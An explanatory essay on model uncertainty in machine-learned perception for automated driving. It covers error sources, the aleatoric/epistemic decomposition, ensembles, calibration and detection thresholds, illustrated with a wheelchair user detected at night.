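# Model Uncertainty in Learned Perception: Its Sources, Diagnosis and Repair

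## What model uncertainty is in a perception system

A perception system turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as a car ahead, a kerb on the right and a person stepping off it. In automated driving, a machine-learning model usually does much of this work. Engineers collect labelled examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs roughly match the labels, so nobody writes the rules it uses to tell a person from a lamp post. The vehicle then relies on the model in scenes that nobody has labelled. Model uncertainty is uncertainty about what the model learned from the examples and what it will decide in operation.

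*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) lists seven factors that make perception uncertain, and model uncertainty is the sixth. It is a position paper that proposes a framework and reports no experiment, so the list is an argument about where to look, and evidence on each factor has to come from other work. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Harakeh and colleagues, 2020) repeats all seven factors.

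### How a learned detector is made and used

The models discussed here are mostly object detectors, which find objects of certain classes and locate them. Building one starts with recordings. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes how nuScenes, one of the most widely used public driving datasets, was recorded and labelled. Two small electric cars, each with six cameras, five radars and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), recorded traffic in Boston and Singapore. The nuScenes team picked 1,000 scenes and took two frames per second from each. Annotators then drew a three-dimensional box around every object in those frames, giving its position, size and heading, and assigned it one of 23 classes. The labelling company ran several rounds of checks that it never documented. The team also ran its own checks, and found several missing objects by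 watching videos of the labelled scenes. It discarded every box that contained no lidar or radar points, since such objects were probably hidden or far away. This is sensible, but it also means that some of the people who are hardest to see are left out of the training data.

The next step is to train the detector, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The training algorithm runs it on a frame, compares its boxes with the boxes people drew, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the difference. It then repeats this with the next frames. A lidar detector used as a baseline in *nuScenes* (2020), the paper that introduced the dataset, went through the data 750 times. After training, engineers freeze the parameters and measure performance on a test set, which is labelled data kept out of training. Czarnecki and Salay assume that no learning happens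 after this point. On the road, the frozen detector receives sensor data and reports a class, a box and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each object.

Suppose such a detector is driving at night on an unlit road, and a wheelchair user is crossing ahead. The detector reports a pedestrian, with a box in about the right place and a score of 0.35, which does not necessarily mean the detection has a 35% chance of being correct. If engineers have set the vehicle's software to discard everything scoring below 0.5, the vehicle will plan its path as if the road were empty.

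### Perception as a kind of measurement

Czarnecki and Salay draw perception as a triangle to locate what could go wrong. Its corners are the real-world situation, the sensor data and the concept, such as "pedestrian" with its relevant attributes (pose, extent, movement, activity). The concept's meaning links it to the situation by defining which situations contain a pedestrian. Perception works in the opposite direction, from the situation to the concept, and has to go through the sensor data.

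With machine learning, the triangle appears twice, first in development and then in operation. During development, the situations are a limited set of examples, human labellers interpret the data, and training turns the labelled data into a model. During operation, the situations are whatever occurs on the road, and the model interprets the data. The trained model links the two triangles, so it carries the errors made in development into operation.

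The paper takes its approach to error from metrology, the science of measurement. The international *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* treats accuracy, or closeness to the true value, as only a qualitative idea, because the true value is generally unknown. Uncertainty, however, describes the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the thing measured, and one can estimate it from observations and background knowledge. Correcting a known systematic error still leaves uncertainty about whether the correction was adequate. Czarnecki and Salay want to apply this standard to all of perception. Even if a pedestrian is in fact standing still, the algorithm can only produce hypotheses about that, some more credible than others.

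How much uncertainty is tolerable depends on the fact in question and on the operational design domain. Czarnecki's *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* describes this domain as the conditions under which the automation can operate a vehicle: time of day, road types, geographic area, traffic and weather. A vehicle whose domain excludes unlit roads at night should never meet the wheelchair user in the example. Czarnecki's later slides, *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, add that a misperception creates a safety risk only if it changes which actions are safe. His sample requirements allow an error level of one in a billion on whether anything obstructs the lane, and one in ten thousand on whether the obstruction is a vehicle or something static. By that logic, it may be tolerable to mistake the wheelchair user for a cyclist, but not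 to miss them altogether.

### Seven possible causes of a score of 0.35

The problem may start with conceptual uncertainty, which means that different people can interpret the same definition differently. Czarnecki and Salay define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider, which leaves it unclear whether a wheelchair user is a pedestrian. Standards have also changed how they classify wheelchairs. On 19 May 2026, ASAM (2026), a standards body for automotive simulation and testing, released version 1.4 of a file format for driving scenarios, which retired "wheelchair" as a category of pedestrian and required users to enter it as a vehicle. Conceptual uncertainty could explain the 0.35 only if the training set contained wheelchair users under more than one class, in which case the detector's score would probably be split between those classes.

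A second candidate is coverage, meaning whether the situations used in development span the concept and the operational design domain. Wheelchair users are scarce in driving datasets. The *data card nuScenes*, a third-party summary, lists 503 boxes for wheelchairs and 208,240 for adult pedestrians. The number of different wheelchair users must be far lower than 503, because annotators boxed the same person again in every frame. Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, labelled more than 90,000 people across six datasets and found that wheelchairs and personal mobility devices such as electric scooters made up less than 1%. (*X World Accessibility Vision and Autonomy Meet* (2021) slightly overstates the problem in claiming that people with disabilities are "entirely absent" from large datasets.) Training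 on too few examples leaves the model's response to wheelchair users poorly determined.

The scene itself can also cause uncertainty. This situation uncertainty arises when distance, darkness, clutter or an obstruction hides the answer from any observer. A wheelchair, for example, can hide part of its user's body. If a careful person looking at the same sensor data could not tell what was there either, 0.35 may be a good score. On the night portion of the *nuScenes* validation data, performance fell by 36% for a lidar detector and by 55% and 58% for two camera detectors, relative to the whole set. Those were 2020 baselines, and the comparison is less clear because night scenes contain few objects and are harder to label. More recently, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reported a rainy-night case in which confidence rose, fell again, and was still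 negligible at the stopping distance of 25.55 metres.

Sensor properties are a separate factor in the framework, covering range, resolution, noise, calibration and placement. If a better camera in the same spot would have raised the score to 0.8, the sensor is a cause. In practice, sensor and scene are hard to separate. *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (Williams, 2025) sorts the sources of trouble into the perceiving machine, the environment and the target, but its example of glare involves both the environment and the machine, because glare occurs when sunlight shines into the camera.

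Labelling uncertainty covers disagreement and mistakes among the annotators. Fernández Llorca and colleagues had five people label the same subset independently. The annotators disagreed on means of transport (walking, cycling, wheelchair and so on) at rates of 2.4% to 11.8%, depending on the dataset. In one picture, a single annotator had apparently swapped the labels of a pedestrian and a cyclist. The people they labelled appeared fairly large in the image, so small, dark figures would presumably produce more disagreement. When a model has only a few hundred wheelchair boxes to learn from, a handful of such mistakes could matter a good deal.

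Operational domain uncertainty is the framework's term for the possibility that conditions in operation differ from those in training. For example, every night scene in the training data may come from lit city streets, or the camera may have been knocked out of alignment. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) notes that developers cannot foresee every situation a system will meet. DREDF's *addressing disability and ableist bias in avs* describes a researcher who tested a model on images of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The model failed to recognise her as a person and indicated that the vehicle should proceed. This is a second-hand account of one case, but it is hard to imagine a test plan that would have included her. Czarnecki and Salay suggest detecting such inputs with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, which it does badly when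 the input is unlike its training data. In his later slides, Czarnecki judged this kind of detection to be still far from useful in practice.

The remaining factor is model uncertainty. To attribute the 0.35 score to it, we would want evidence that the sensor data contained enough information to identify a person, that the concept and labels were sound, and that a different model, or the same model with more or better training, would have given a high score. Czarnecki and Salay say model uncertainty depends on the model class, the model's capacity, the training data and the training procedure. The model class is the family of functions that training chooses from, such as a particular network architecture. Capacity is roughly how complicated a function the model can represent. The training procedure includes the measure of error and the length of training. Training data also fall under coverage,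 so the two factors overlap, and a shortage of wheelchair users in the data is a problem for both.

The paper uses a low-confidence pedestrian detection to illustrate model uncertainty. According to the paper, such a detection "indicates a potential weakness in the model which must be diagnosed and addressed", for example by adding training data or changing the model class. The weakness is only potential because darkness alone can lower the score. In that case, retraining would waste effort or, worse, teach the detector to be confident about things the sensors do not show. The paper offers no procedure for distinguishing a model weakness from the effect of darkness.

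### What was learned and what will be decided

The definition of model uncertainty combines two unknowns. One is the rule that a trained detector follows. Engineers can print all of the detector's few million parameters, but those numbers do not describe the rule. Suppose nearly all the pedestrians in the training data were upright and walking. The detector might have learned to rely on the outline of the whole body, a pair of legs, or a head above shoulders. All three rules find walking pedestrians, so the training results do not show which one the detector learned. Only the head-and-shoulders rule has much chance of finding a pedestrian in a wheelchair.

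Even someone who understood a detector's rule would not know every decision it will make. A frozen detector gives a definite output for any given image, but tonight's image does not exist yet. A lighter jacket or the headlights of an oncoming car might move the score from 0.35 to 0.55 and across the braking threshold. Conversely, an engineer could log a detector's decisions on one stretch of road for months and still not know which cue it relied on.

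Accuracy on a test set doesn't establish which rule a model learned or what it will decide in future. All three rules in the example would score about the same on a test set full of walkers. The score is also an average over the cases that happen to be in the test. A detector that found every adult pedestrian in nuScenes and missed every wheelchair user would still have found 99.8% of the two groups combined. The official detection benchmark doesn't score the detection of wheelchair users at all, because it excludes classes with fewer than 10,000 annotations. The choice of cases can also change a result greatly. The lidar baseline in *nuScenes* reached an average precision (a standard score for detectors) of about 1% on bicycles. When the team counted only bicycles on roads and pavements, it rose to 30%, probably because the rest were mostly parked and half hidden.

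A separate test on wheelchair users would help, but a small sample would limit what it could show. A detector that misses 14% of wheelchair users would still find all 20 in a test about one time in twenty. The test and training portions of nuScenes also have the same distribution of countries, rain and night, so a good test result applies to the road only to the extent that the road resembles the dataset. Czarnecki and Salay therefore treat test accuracy as one input to an estimate of uncertainty, along with the quality and representativeness of the test set.

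### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Most research on the subject uses a coarser division than the seven factors, separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty remains for any model because the sensor data do not fully determine the answer. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. In Feng and colleagues' driving examples, a distant object that returns only a few lidar points should produce high aleatoric uncertainty, and a kind of object missing from the training data should produce high epistemic uncertainty. *UECP* (2026), on vehicles that pool their perception, still uses this division. It attributes aleatoric uncertainty to sensor noise, environmental variability and measurement error, and epistemic uncertainty to limited data or gaps in coverage.

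Gansch and Adee, in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, explain the difference between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty with an imaginary universe of two planets. An observer repeatedly records where the planets are and works out the probability of finding one in a given region. More observations make those probabilities more exact, which reduces epistemic uncertainty. Where a planet is at this instant remains a matter of chance within that model, so this uncertainty is aleatoric. They note that it is irreducible only for a given choice of model, since Newton's laws would predict the position outright. Similarly, darkness on the unlit road makes the wheelchair user's identity uncertain for any model that depends on an ordinary camera, but a thermal camera might remove the doubt. Gansch and Adee add a third kind, ontological uncertainty, for cases where the whole model is wrong, such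 as when an unsuspected third planet turns up. The woman travelling backwards in her wheelchair is close to such a case.

The wheelchair user at night probably involves both aleatoric uncertainty from the darkness and epistemic uncertainty from the 503 boxes. A single score of 0.35 does not separate them. Feng and colleagues warn that even methods built to capture one kind can also capture some of the other.

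They also use "model uncertainty" as another name for epistemic uncertainty, which is easy to confuse with Czarnecki and Salay's sense of the term. The two senses overlap but are not the same. An unfamiliar road raises epistemic uncertainty, but Czarnecki and Salay classify it under the operational domain. A detector that has learned a bad rule may also apply it with high confidence, so its measured epistemic uncertainty can be low even though the engineers are wrong about what it learned.

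## Where the gap between learning and operation comes from

The common methods for measuring epistemic uncertainty capture only part of what engineers do not know about a detector, so they can miss a bad rule that the detector applies with high confidence. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, divide epistemic uncertainty into five parts and check which of them the common methods measure. The division is easiest to follow for a network that outputs a number, such as an estimate of the distance to a pedestrian in a camera image.

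### Five parts of the gap

A model class contains one function for every setting of the parameters. The approximation error is the error that remains in the function closest to the truth, and more data of the same kind cannot remove it. Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, give the example of a fork in the road. If the model's output must follow a single bell curve, its prediction is the average of the two lanes, which sends the car between them.

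Training usually does not find the best function in the class. If engineers could re-record the whole training set many times and train many networks on each version, the average of all those networks would probably still differ from the best function. This difference is the estimation bias. It comes from the finite dataset and from regularisation, which is any technique that stops a network from fitting its examples too closely, such as penalising large parameters or ending training early.

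Individual networks scatter around their average. Dataset variance is the scatter caused by which examples the team happened to collect. Procedural variance is the scatter that remains when only the random seed changes. The seed sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples.

The remaining part is distribution shift, which corresponds to operational domain uncertainty in the seven-factor list. For example, if the camera is misaligned, the same image corresponds to a different distance, so a network that was right on average no longer is.

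Jiménez and colleagues define both kinds of bias as differences in expected loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions, so that the two can be added. Approximation error is the loss of the best function in the class minus that of the truth. Estimation bias is the loss of the average trained network minus that of the best function. An average of many functions need not belong to the class, so estimation bias defined this way can in principle be negative.

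These parts do not correspond one to one with the four influences that Czarnecki and Salay name. The model class mainly determines the approximation error. Higher capacity lowers that error, but in the classical account given by Kato and colleagues, it also makes the best function harder to find and raises variance. Training data affect almost every part. A small dataset raises estimation bias and dataset variance and makes the result more sensitive to the seed, and gaps in the data can make ordinary roads a case of distribution shift. The training procedure affects both estimation bias and variance, often in opposite directions. Stronger regularisation makes the predictions of retrained networks more similar, but those predictions may share the same error.

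Jiménez and colleagues think approximation error matters little for large neural networks, since these can in theory approximate almost any function. Kato and colleagues are more cautious, because the theory doesn't guarantee that training will find the function or that the network needed will be of a practical size. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) add in *DEUP* that the functions a network can learn depend on its training data and computing budget as well as its architecture. New examples in a region where the network is biased can therefore reduce the bias, even with the architecture unchanged. This helps anyone trying to fix a detector with data, but it also makes the two kinds of bias hard to tell apart in practice.

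The terminology is inconsistent. Jiménez and colleagues give "model uncertainty" a third sense, approximation error plus estimation bias. They use "distributional uncertainty" for shift, but Kato and colleagues cite a paper that uses it for what others call model misspecification. Czarnecki and Salay's broad sense of "model uncertainty" suits perception best. Two networks trained from different seeds may make different decisions about the same pedestrian. This is uncertainty about what a model will decide, so the term should include variance. The narrower quantity is already called bias.

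Researchers also disagree about how to classify shift. Jiménez and colleagues count it as epistemic, whereas Czarnecki and Salay list operational domain uncertainty separately from model uncertainty. Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando, in a different paper with the same short title, *Position*, also treat domain uncertainty as a third source, beside aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Listing shift separately is useful in practice because a team can look for it by comparing inputs alone. Czarnecki and Salay propose measuring it by the frequency of novel inputs on the road.

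### The decomposition in numbers

For one image $x$, let $y$ be the pedestrian's actual distance and $f(x)$ the average distance over all situations that would produce that same image. The variance of $y$ around $f(x)$ is the noise, $\sigma^2(x)$. Let $D$ stand for the training set and $s$ for the seed, so that $\hat f_{D,s}(x)$ is the estimate from one particular trained network, and let $\bar f(x)$ be the average estimate over all possible training sets and seeds. The expected squared error is then

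$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f_{D,s}(x))^2\big] = \sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_{D,s}\big(\hat f_{D,s}(x)\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over new cases, training sets and seeds, and $\mathrm{Var}$ means variance over whatever its subscript lists. The terms on the right are noise, squared bias and variance. No cross terms survive, because the noise in a new case has nothing to do with the trained network, and because the networks' deviations from their own average cancel out. For class probabilities the formula has the same shape. Entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) replaces the noise variance, and a measure of mismatch between two probability distributions replaces the squares.

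The law of total variance splits the last term again:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{D,s}(\hat f_{D,s}) = \mathrm{Var}_{D}\big(\mathbb{E}_{s}[\hat f_{D,s}]\big) + \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{s}(\hat f_{D,s}\mid D)\big]$$

The first term on the right is dataset variance, which is how much the average over seeds varies between training sets. The second is procedural variance, which is how much results vary between seeds on a fixed training set, averaged over training sets. Shift has no separate term. The formula takes $f$ as given, but under shift the $f$ on the road may differ from the $f$ behind the training data, and the difference then appears as extra bias.

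In an invented example, a pedestrian stands 20 metres away, and networks built in a certain way estimate the distance as 23 metres on average.

| Part | Square metres | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.25 | The image leaves the distance open by about 0.5 m |
| Squared bias | 9 | The average network is 3 m too far |
| Dataset variance | 4 | A new training set would move the estimate by about 2 m |
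| Procedural variance | 1 | A new seed would move it by about 1 m |
| Total | 14.25 | A typical error of about 3.8 m |

The team trains an ensemble of ten networks on its only dataset, using different seeds, and most predict between 22 and 24 metres. The spread of their predictions estimates the procedural variance of 1, so the team would report 23 metres, give or take 1. With another dataset, the predictions might have clustered around 21 or 25 metres, but the ensemble can't show this, or that the cluster is centred in the wrong place. Averaging the ten predictions helps only a little, because it cuts the procedural variance from 1 to 0.1 and the total to 13.35. The error is also dangerous, because the planned braking distance would include three metres of road that don't exist.

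### An experiment where the truth is known

On a real road nobody knows $f$, and nobody has twenty independent versions of the training set. Jiménez and colleagues therefore generated data from a formula. The input $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and the output is

$$y=\sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right)+\text{noise}$$

with a noise variance of $x^4$. Near 0 the curve swings up and down rapidly with almost no noise, so it is hard to learn but fully learnable. Near 1 the curve is simple and the noise is large. A good method should therefore give high epistemic and low aleatoric uncertainty on the left, and the reverse on the right.

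The reference variance was measured across 200 networks, with 10 trained from different seeds on each of 20 sampled datasets. It includes both the variance due to the dataset and the variance due to the training procedure. The measurement was repeated for datasets of 50, 100 and 500 points. The reference was then compared with the variance of a deep ensemble, which is ten networks of the same architecture trained on one dataset.

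With 100 training points, the reference variance averaged 0.041 and the ensemble's averaged 0.007. With 500 points, the figures were 0.013 and 0.004. The ensemble also missed the bias. On the left, the networks departed from the curve in much the same way, so measured epistemic uncertainty was low where the predictions were worst. With 100 points, the networks' average deviation from the true curve was 0.147. Squared to match the units of variance, that is about 0.022, three times the variance the ensemble measured.

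The researchers also ran the experiment on real data from 1.2 million New York taxi trips, with the logarithm of trip duration as the target. They split the data into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each. The total variance, calculated from their published averages, was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was procedural and 0.0033 came from the data. The ensemble's estimate was 0.0083, about a third too low, which is a much smaller shortfall than in the synthetic case.

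Repeating this for a pedestrian detector would be expensive, and it might not work at all for rare objects. Dividing the 503 wheelchair boxes in nuScenes among 20 subsets would leave about 25 in each.

### How bias turns into a noise estimate

Missing the bias would be bad enough, but some of it can also reappear as aleatoric uncertainty. Many networks output two numbers for each input, an estimate $\hat f$ and a variance $v$ meant to represent the noise. Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over the examples:

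$$\frac{(y-\hat f)^2}{2v}+\frac{\log v}{2}$$

A large $v$ softens the penalty for a wrong estimate, and the logarithm stops the network from making $v$ large everywhere. If one holds $\hat f$ fixed and looks for the $v$ that minimises the average, the answer is the average squared error. That error contains the noise, but it also contains whatever the network consistently gets wrong:

$$\mathbb{E}[v]=\big(f(x)-\hat f(x)\big)^2+\sigma^2(x)$$

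A network that predicts a distance of 23 metres for the pedestrian would thus learn a noise variance of 9.25 instead of the true value of 0.25. Engineers who mistook this number for the true noise would conclude that no network could estimate the distance from the camera image to within three metres. They might buy a better camera or accept the error as unavoidable, even though better training would have removed most of it.

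In the synthetic experiment, the ensemble estimated a large amount of noise on the left side of the curve, where the data had almost none. Five times as much data reduced the average gap between estimated and true noise from 0.235 to 0.122, but the overestimate on the left persisted. Jiménez and colleagues suggest that this happened because the points lay roughly symmetrically around the learned curve, so the real swings looked like random scatter.

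The variance output learns from errors on the training examples, so it can absorb a bias only if the bias shows up in those errors. This matters for rare objects, because a big enough network can memorise the few wheelchair users in its training set and make only tiny errors on them. It would then presumably give a low noise estimate for the next wheelchair user, however wrong its distance estimate was, and the bias would appear in neither uncertainty estimate.

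### Is a partial estimate good enough?

Jiménez et al. call current estimates of epistemic uncertainty fundamentally incomplete, which is hard to dispute in the case of bias. If every network in an ensemble makes the same mistake, their disagreement is zero, and no calculation on their outputs can reveal the mistake without outside information about the truth. Lahlou et al. and Kato et al. make the same point.

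The case for variance is weaker. In Jiménez and colleagues' own synthetic data, the procedural part was larger than the dataset part at almost every point, and the two rose and fell together. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, found much the same in four classification tasks: two on everyday photographs, one on skin lesions and one on news articles. They imitated new datasets by randomly reweighting the training examples, then trained an ensemble on each reweighted version. On average, the part due to the data was 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the part due to seeds. An ordinary ensemble trained on the full data ranked the test cases in nearly the same order as the seed part did, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.96 (1 would mean an identical order).

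Jain and Bates point out that many uses only require ranking inputs by uncertainty. A team choosing which thousand frames to send to annotators needs the most uncertain frames to come first, but doesn't need to know whether the uncertainty is 1 or 5 square metres. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the popular measures can be useful for deciding which data to acquire even if they are poor estimators of the quantities they are said to measure.

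This is a good reply as far as variance goes. But Jain and Bates assume that the model class contains the truth, which excludes approximation error, and they compare the ensemble's ranking with the part of the variance that comes from the seed rather than with actual errors. Reweighting also cannot produce an example that the dataset lacks. If bias follows a different pattern from variance, the ranking will put confidently wrong cases at the bottom, although those are the cases a safety engineer most wants to see. Jiménez and colleagues say that bias was largely uncorrelated with the estimates, but the figures they cite are averages for each method, which can't show whether the two vary together from case to case.

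A ranking cannot show whether a system meets a numerical requirement, such as the one-in-a-billion limit in Czarnecki's slides. For safety-critical uses, Jiménez and colleagues advise checking bias separately on held-out data or with expert knowledge, using several methods at once, and treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. Their own results suggest that the last piece of advice may be unsafe, because the estimates can be far too high. With 100 training points, two approximate Bayesian methods (which work with a probability distribution over the network's parameters) gave average variances of 2.1 and 4.2, against a reference of 0.041. Jiménez and colleagues attribute these overestimates to the methods' failure to learn the curve.

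### Predicting the error directly

Disagreement between networks can't reveal an error they all share, so Lahlou and colleagues train a second model to predict how wrong the first one will be. They define epistemic uncertainty as excess risk, the expected loss at a given input minus the loss even a perfect model would incur there. With squared error, this is $(\hat f(x)-f(x))^2$. A network that predicts 23 metres for a pedestrian at 20 metres has an excess risk of 9, regardless of what other networks predict.

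The method runs the trained network on labelled examples that it never saw in training and records its error on each. The second model learns to predict those errors from the input, usually with some extra features such as how common similar inputs were in the training data. Subtracting an estimate of the noise gives

$$u(x)=e(x)-a(x)$$

where $e(x)$ is the predicted error, $a(x)$ the estimated noise and $u(x)$ the epistemic uncertainty.

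In one test, the main network was trained on ten classes of small everyday images and was then shown photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of those classes. Its predicted uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.426 with the actual errors, compared with 0.381 for a deep ensemble. The two methods tied at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones, scoring 0.933 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain in correlation was small, and the benchmark is old and easy.

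Lahlou and colleagues put the training cost of one version of the method at about that of an ensemble of five networks. The data may cost more. The second model needs labelled examples that the first did not train on, and for wheelchair users those are the scarcest examples of all. If the held-out set contains none, the second model has no errors on them to learn from. (A team that keeps labelling new data can get round part of this by testing the current network on each new batch before training on it.)

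The noise is also hard to estimate. A laboratory can repeat a measurement and look at the spread, but a vehicle doesn't meet the same scene twice. Lahlou and colleagues suggest setting $a(x)$ to zero where no estimate exists, which makes $u(x)$ an upper bound. A distant pedestrian in the dark would then score as high as an unfamiliar one nearby, and the method would no longer separate objects that are hard to perceive from rare ones.

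### Can aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty be separated?

The decomposition above separates noise from everything else exactly, but people still dispute what the two words mean and whether anyone can estimate the quantities.

People use "epistemic" both for the uncertainty that a particular calculation yields and for the uncertainty that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that these can differ. It constructs a case in which the standard calculation labels all the uncertainty epistemic, yet no amount of further deployment data reduces it, and a single observation of another kind removes it entirely. A rough driving analogue is a fleet that records only by day. More daytime recordings will not teach a network how a reflective jacket looks in headlights, but a few night recordings might.

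The boundary also depends on the choice of model, as Gansch and Adee noted, so *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls the split a modelling convention. A change to the system can lower one kind of uncertainty and raise the other. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates this with two classes that overlap when a model has one input feature. Adding a second feature separates the classes and lowers aleatoric uncertainty, but it also raises epistemic uncertainty because the same examples are spread over a larger space with more gaps. Fitting a thermal camera to the car would probably have both effects.

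Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to estimate separately. For classification, the usual method takes the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction as the total uncertainty, the average entropy of the individual predictions as the aleatoric part, and the difference as the epistemic part. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, note that the two parts are highly correlated in practice. They also show that many combinations of values are impossible for a finite ensemble. When the ensemble is very confident, its aleatoric estimate must exceed its epistemic one, whatever the real source of the uncertainty. This helps explain epistemic collapse, in which epistemic estimates shrink as models grow. Larger ensembles ease the problem.

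Other researchers think the distinction is worth saving. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, report that Sale and colleagues attribute the problem to the current mathematical frameworks rather than the idea itself. Alamri and colleagues derive the competing measures from a single formula, in which the choice of loss determines the measure. On this view, two measures that disagree are measuring different things. The formula also contains a bias term that can't be computed without the true distribution, so their account faces the same gap as Jiménez and colleagues'.

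*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) takes a more practical approach. It trains one part of a network to predict reducible error (epistemic uncertainty) and another to predict how ambiguous the labels are (aleatoric uncertainty). Across five benchmarks, this substantially reduced the correlation between the two estimates, and the aleatoric estimate followed the ambiguity in the labels. The method needs data that record this ambiguity, for instance through disagreement among several annotators. Driving datasets that keep only one final box per object discard this information.

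## How a perception model's confidence is measured

Every common detector attaches a score to each object it detects, and engineers usually check this score first when deciding how far to trust a detection. The score comes from a single network, so it doesn't measure whether another network trained on the same data would agree. Other methods compare several predictions for the same scene, train the network to output its uncertainty directly, or check how closely the scene resembles the training data.

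### The score and its calibration

For each candidate box and class, the last layer of a detector produces a number called a logit, which can be of any size. YOLOv8, a fast and popular camera detector, converts the logit $z$ into a score:

$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 3 gives a score of 0.95, and a logit of 0 gives 0.5. The wheelchair user's score of 0.35 corresponds to a logit of about −0.6. Training raises the logit where annotators drew a box of that class and lowers it elsewhere. This does not ensure calibration, which means that the scores match how often reports are correct.

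To check calibration, engineers run the detector on labelled images, sort its reports into bins by score and count how many in each bin are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_t \frac{N_t}{N}\,\lvert p_t-\hat p_t\rvert$$

Here $N_t$ is the number of reports in bin $t$, $N$ is the total, $p_t$ is the average score in the bin and $\hat p_t$ is the share that was correct. Suppose a detector reports 1,000 pedestrians, 800 with scores averaging 0.9 and 200 with scores averaging 0.35. If 720 of the first group are real, the share correct is 0.9 and there is no gap. If 120 of the second group are real, the share correct is 0.6 and the gap is 0.25. The second bin holds 20% of the reports, so the error is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

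Temperature scaling is a simple correction that divides every logit by one constant, fitted on held-out labelled data. A constant of 2 turns a score of 0.95 into 0.81. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) reports that Kuzucu and colleagues found that well-designed corrections of this kind, applied after training, can beat methods that build calibration into training. Temperature scaling doesn't change how the detector ranks its boxes by confidence, so it doesn't help the detector tell people from lamp posts.

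Calibration is harder to define for detectors than for classifiers because it requires a rule for when a box is correct. A box usually counts as correct if its intersection over union with a labeled box, the area the two share divided by the total area they cover, is at least about 0.5. The measured calibration error also depends on which boxes are counted. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that detectors produce many boxes with scores near zero. If the detector above also produced 9,000 boxes scored 0.01, of which 1% were correct, its calibration error would fall from 0.05 to 0.005, even though its pedestrian reports had not changed.

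Good calibration isn't enough either. A detector that scored every report 0.6 and was right 60% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would be useless for telling good reports from bad ones. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend also using proper scoring rules, which reward probabilities that are both calibrated and close to 0 or 1. One such rule is the negative logarithm of the probability the detector gave to the true outcome. For a real pedestrian, a score of 0.9 receives a penalty of 0.11, and a score of 0.35 receives a penalty of 1.05.

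Calibration can also worsen when conditions change. Barbarit--Gaboriau, Laghmara and colleagues (2026), in *Ev-YOLO*, trained the smallest YOLOv8 on 6,481 images from KITTI, a German driving dataset. Its calibration error was 0.034 on held-out KITTI images, 0.188 on nuScenes and 0.154 on MUSES, a dataset recorded in bad weather. The model's confidence scores had become much too high. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Average precision fell by as much as 62.9% at night. The three YOLO models had the lowest calibration error of the five, so the effect may depend on the detector's design.

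The score requires no extra computing time. It best captures the kinds of ambiguity that were common in training, such as dark shapes that turned out to be people half the time. It is a poor measure of variance, because it comes from one network, and of bias, because a bad rule can produce high scores.

### Where to cut the scores

Driving software discards reports below some threshold, and evaluations commonly fix it at 0.3 or 0.5, as *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) notes. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, derive the threshold from costs instead. Suppose missing an object is as bad as $\lambda$ false alarms, and a box has a calibrated probability $p$ of being real. Keeping the box has an expected cost of $1-p$, and discarding it has an expected cost of $\lambda p$. The software should therefore keep the box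 if

$$p\ge\frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

The threshold is 0.5 if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 0.05 if a miss is 19 times as bad. If 0.35 were a calibrated probability, the software should keep the detection of the wheelchair user as long as a miss is at least 1.9 times as bad as a false alarm. Hardly anyone would dispute that it is when a person is in the road.

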